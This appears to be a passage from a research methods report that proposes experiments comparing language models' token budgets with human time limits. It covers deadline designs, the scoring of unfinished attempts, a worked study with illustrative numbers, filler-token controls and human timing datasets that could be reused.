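The comparison should use the limits researchers assign, not the time or tokens each attempt happens to take. Heitz simulated three deadlines with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%. Under any one deadline, slower answers could be more accurate, less accurate or equally accurate, depending on whether errors tended to be fast or slow. *Fast and slow errors* notes that in a simple version of the standard theory, speed and accuracy are unrelated within each condition, even though time pressure lowers accuracy overall.

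People and models also need the same warning of when they must answer. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) explains that people who know a deadline is approaching should settle for less and less evidence. Psychologists can prevent such planning with a response signal, which comes at an unpredictable moment and requires an immediate answer. Heitz cites a direct comparison in which deadlines and response signals gave similar curves, although scores were somewhat lower with the signal.

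A token cap stated in the prompt is like a deadline, and an unannounced cut-off is like a response signal. The difference could be large when the cap is far below the model's usual length. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning normally used about 6,066 tokens per problem, and a cap of 1,024 lowered its accuracy from 72% to 53%. If the model had no warning of the cap, the matching human test would interrupt people after about a sixth of their usual time.

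Asking a model to hurry is a much weaker method. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), urgent wording reduced token use by an average of 10.6% on simple science questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on harder science questions. Effort settings can be weak too. Hu and Wang found that changing them hardly affected token counts on arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to record how many tokens a model uses under each cap. If it uses 5,000 tokens under caps of both 8,000 and 16,000, they can't tell from equal scores what another 8,000 tokens would do. They could then prompt the model to keep working, as long as they also prompted people who tried to leave early.

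Some attempts will reach the token limit without an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) counts these separately. It shows three attempts by one model to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, another gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and the third was still calculating when it reached the limit of 4,096.

Counting only finished attempts can reverse the apparent effect of a larger token budget. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts finish within 1,000 tokens and 18 of those are right, while 80 finish within 4,000 tokens and 60 of those are right. Accuracy among finished attempts falls from 90% to 75%, although the larger budget produces more than three times as many right answers.

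Asking for a best guess at the limit means no attempt is scored as unfinished, but the score then depends on how the researchers get the guess. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared two ways of finishing interrupted attempts at multiple-choice questions. The model either had to answer at once, or a separate decision model, Jev, read the unfinished reasoning and picked an option. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, using Jev raised accuracy over forced answers by 4.1 percentage points overall and by 8.6 points on the interrupted questions. Given only the question, Jev was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for models that had to answer after 500 tokens. A separate model can therefore raise the score through its own ability to answer the questions, so a comparison with people should use the original model's own guess.

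### A worked design

The numbers in this example are illustrative. In a pilot study without limits, people take a median of 8 minutes per problem and a model uses a median of 8,000 tokens. The researchers then write 120 new problems of the same kinds and assign limits at random:

| | People | Each model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens |
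| Attempts | 300 people, each with two different problems per deadline | 20 runs per problem under each cap |
| Total attempts | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 95% margin of error at each limit | About 4 points | About 2 points |
| Largest possible use | 620 hours | 149 million tokens |
| Cost | $18,600 at $30 an hour | $1,490 at $10 per million tokens |

Nobody sees the same problem twice, and each problem gets five people per deadline. Everyone knows the limit in advance and gives a best guess when it arrives. The results might look like this:

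| Limit | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes or 2,000 tokens | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| 4 minutes or 4,000 tokens | 35% | 34% | 44% |
| 8 minutes or 8,000 tokens | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 16 minutes or 16,000 tokens | 62% | 61% | 51% |
| 32 minutes or 32,000 tokens | 70% | 71% | 50% |

Model A supports the returns claim because it needs about 1,000 tokens for each human minute at every score. Model B counts against the claim because it needs 500 tokens for each human minute to reach 35% but 1,000 to reach 50%, and it never reaches 62%.

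Between the 8-minute and 32-minute limits, people gain 20 points and Model B gains none. If each person's results at the same deadline are slightly correlated, the margin of error on this 20-point difference is about 6 points. The design would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points.

These margins apply to the 120 problems in the study. If the difference between the human and model gains had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, the margin for other problems of the same kinds would be about 8 points.

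A bigger difficulty is finding problems that suit both people and models. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggested that, without any chain of thought, it could solve about half of tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, so the leading models might solve nearly all the 8-minute problems under the smallest cap, leaving no curve to compare. Researchers could use smaller models, or give specialists harder problems with deadlines of 2 to 32 hours. The second option would take up to 37,200 hours of human work, or about $2.8 million at $75 an hour.

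### Conversion: predicting results on new tasks

A fair test of the conversion claim would estimate the rate on one set of tasks and then apply it unchanged to others. Suppose a model succeeds on half of a set of software tasks when it gets 1 million tokens for each hour a task takes a person. Researchers would then give the model bookkeeping tasks that take people four hours, with 4 million tokens for each task. If the rate still holds, the model should succeed on about half of them. The researchers would repeat the test with later models.

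If the model solved 30% of the tasks, the researchers would know that the rate was wrong but not by how much, so they should also test the model with a third of the budget and with three times the budget. If it solves more than half the tasks with 1.3 million tokens, or fewer than half with 12 million, the rate is wrong by more than a factor of three.

The tolerable error depends on how people will use the rate. If the supply of tokens triples every year, an error of a factor of three shifts the predicted date of reaching a given workforce size by one year, which some forecasters might accept. A company planning next year's spending might accept no more than a factor of 1.5. Researchers should set this limit before they see the results, because almost any error can look small on a logarithmic scale.

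Existing results suggest that a rate may not hold from one generation of models to the next. McFadyen and colleagues found that output tokens fell more on hacking exercises than on software repairs. Forecasters could lower the rate each year, but they would need a different adjustment for each kind of work.

The choice of domains also matters, because a test that includes visual computer use would be harder than one that only moves from one kind of programming to another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found much shorter time horizons in visual computer use than in software.

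The main confound is the skill of the people whose times are measured. METR reports that its testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that those who do software tasks have more than those who do machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Because more experienced people finish sooner, a difference between domains could come from the testers' experience instead of the models.

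Timing people is expensive, so researchers may want to use models to estimate the human times. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to predict human completion times from models' performance, and it also includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need for a hacking exercise. Using times predicted from model performance would make this test circular, because tasks on which models do poorly would automatically get longer human times.

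### Reach: what remains unsolved when the curve is flat

To test the reach claim, researchers would raise a model's token budget until its score stopped improving, then give the unsolved tasks to specialists for several weeks. If the claim is true, larger budgets should keep reducing the number of tasks that only people can solve. It would be strong evidence against the claim if the specialists solved tasks in two weeks that the model still couldn't solve after two more tenfold increases in its budget.

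Deciding when a curve is flat is difficult. McFadyen and colleagues use a threshold of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. At that slope, the last doubling adds 0.3 points. With five runs of each of 100 tasks, that is one or two extra successes in 500. On the 12 FrontierMath tasks, a single late success would put the curve above the threshold.

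A flat stretch over a full tenfold increase would be better evidence. Stopping at 10 million tokens would have wrongly counted about 8% of AISI's hacking exercises as out of reach. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a success rate of up to 14%.

Researchers should apply the same standard to people and models. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable by a model if at least two of five runs solve it, so researchers could count a task as solvable by people if at least two of five specialists solve it. If five specialists each spent 80 hours on each of 20 unsolved tasks, the test would take 8,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $75 an hour.

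Researchers also need to check why the model's runs ended. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 19% of its failed attempts at a set of hacking tasks, while another reached the limit in about 81%. The researchers suspected that the second model was using its tokens unproductively rather than simply needing more of them. Many of the failed runs that McFadyen and colleagues studied ended instead because the model kept repeating its answer.

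The main confound is that specialists have other help besides time, such as experiments and conversations with colleagues. A model may fail because it lacks a tool that the specialists used. Researchers should provide the same tools and sources where they can, then give the model the key idea from a human solution and see whether it can finish. If it can, the model was able to do the rest of the work but had not found the idea even with more tokens.

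### Replacing the chain of thought with filler

Extra tokens could raise a model's score just by giving it more positions to compute with. To separate this effect from the value of the written steps, researchers can compare the model's answers after its own chain of thought, after the same number of filler tokens, and with no intermediate tokens.

If tokens work like thinking time, the real chain should help much more than filler on problems where each step depends on the last. If filler produced most of the gain, the extra tokens would be more like additional people working briefly in parallel. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helps some large models on some tasks, so researchers should compare the chain with filler on several kinds of problem.

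This comparison has two confounds. A finished chain usually contains the answer, which the model can copy. Researchers should therefore cut the chain just before the answer first appears and match the filler to the shortened length. Filler may also do badly because it is unfamiliar to the model. Training a copy of the model on filler would help check this, though Pfau and colleagues found such training difficult.

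People could also take a version of the test. One group would get ten extra minutes to think about a problem, and another would spend those ten minutes counting backwards aloud before answering. If only the first group improved, the benefit would come from using the time to think, not from the delay.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A second test of mechanism compares one long attempt with several short ones that each start from scratch. One person gets an hour on a problem, while four others get 15 minutes each, and the group succeeds if any member solves it. Similarly, a model gets either one run of 60,000 tokens or four runs of 15,000. If each short attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of the four succeeds 59% of the time. The long attempt has to succeed more often than that to show that continuing is better than starting over.

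If tokens are like time, models should benefit most from working without interruption on the same tasks where people do. If people needed a full uninterrupted hour on a task but a model did just as well with fresh starts, that would be evidence against the analogy. *EdgeBench* and *Infrathon* found that agents benefited from long runs, but neither study included people.

Four people differ from one another more than four runs of the same model do. Each person brings different knowledge, which raises the chance that at least one will succeed and makes short human attempts look better. One person can't make four independent attempts, because they would remember the earlier ones. Researchers could partly correct for the greater variation among people by also testing groups of four models with different training.

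### People who give up and other practical problems

Timing people on tasks takes many hours, and many attempts fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts at its longer tasks, only 286 succeeded.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains how unfinished attempts can distort the human times. Participants could drop tasks when they were not making progress, most had to stop after about eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful attempts. Suppose four of ten people finish a task in 4 hours and the other six give up after 6 hours. METR's method gives 4 hours, although more than half the group had not finished after 6.

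The contributor also distrusts the estimates METR used for tasks that nobody completed. For the contributor's own task, METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor says they were honest, but a better study would remove the incentive by paying people for the whole session whether or not they succeeded. It would also record when each person stopped. Random deadlines also help, because researchers can score everyone at the deadline, including people who have given up.

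Other obstacles concern the models:

- **Hidden reasoning.** Some companies report how many reasoning tokens a model used but do not show the text. Researchers can still test ordering and returns with those counts, but replacing the chain with filler requires a model whose reasoning they can see and edit.
- **Different tokenizers.** *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* reports token counts using the tokenizer of one model, GPT-4o. *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of software agents, estimated generated tokens from the number of characters, at about 4.1 characters per token. Either method gives a common unit for visible text. Comparing one model under several caps does not require a common unit.
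- **Problems seen in training.** A model may need few tokens for a problem it remembers, while the problem still takes a person an hour. New problems should stay private until the study ends, and researchers can change the names and numbers in older ones to see whether token counts rise.

Participants working at home could also paste a problem into a chatbot, so the human half of these experiments probably needs supervised sessions.

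### Data that researchers could reuse now

Several existing datasets already contain the expensive half of an experiment, the human attempts:

| Dataset | Human data | Possible use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 4,091 attempts at 400 puzzles | Testing models on the same puzzles with random token caps | Assigned deadlines and participant identifiers |
| Relational reasoning | 20,052 attempts at 86 problems | Testing ordering with repeated runs | Problems hard enough for current models |
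| Arthur's everyday stories | 120 people, 160 problems | Testing ordering on newer models | Certainty that models have not seen the problems |
| METR's timed tasks | More than 800 attempts, on tasks of 1 second to 16 hours | Estimating a conversion rate for software | Enough long tasks and other kinds of work |
| Lichess games | 12.49 million games at 11 time settings | Estimating how move quality changes with time | Random assignment, since players choose their settings |

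Long tasks are scarce outside METR's collection too. AISI says its longer time-horizon estimates rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. New human data would therefore be most valuable for tasks that take a day or longer.

The model half of the returns test is the easiest place to start. In Wang's proposed budget experiment, researchers would use the same procedure at every budget to get an answer when the tokens run out, and also measure hedging and repetition. If accuracy rises with the budget, a model's long failures may be part of a search that is useful on average. If accuracy stays flat while the text becomes longer and more repetitive, the extra tokens are mostly waste. Running all 400 ARC puzzles 20 times at each of the worked design's five caps would take at most 496 million output tokens, or about $5,000 at $10 per million.
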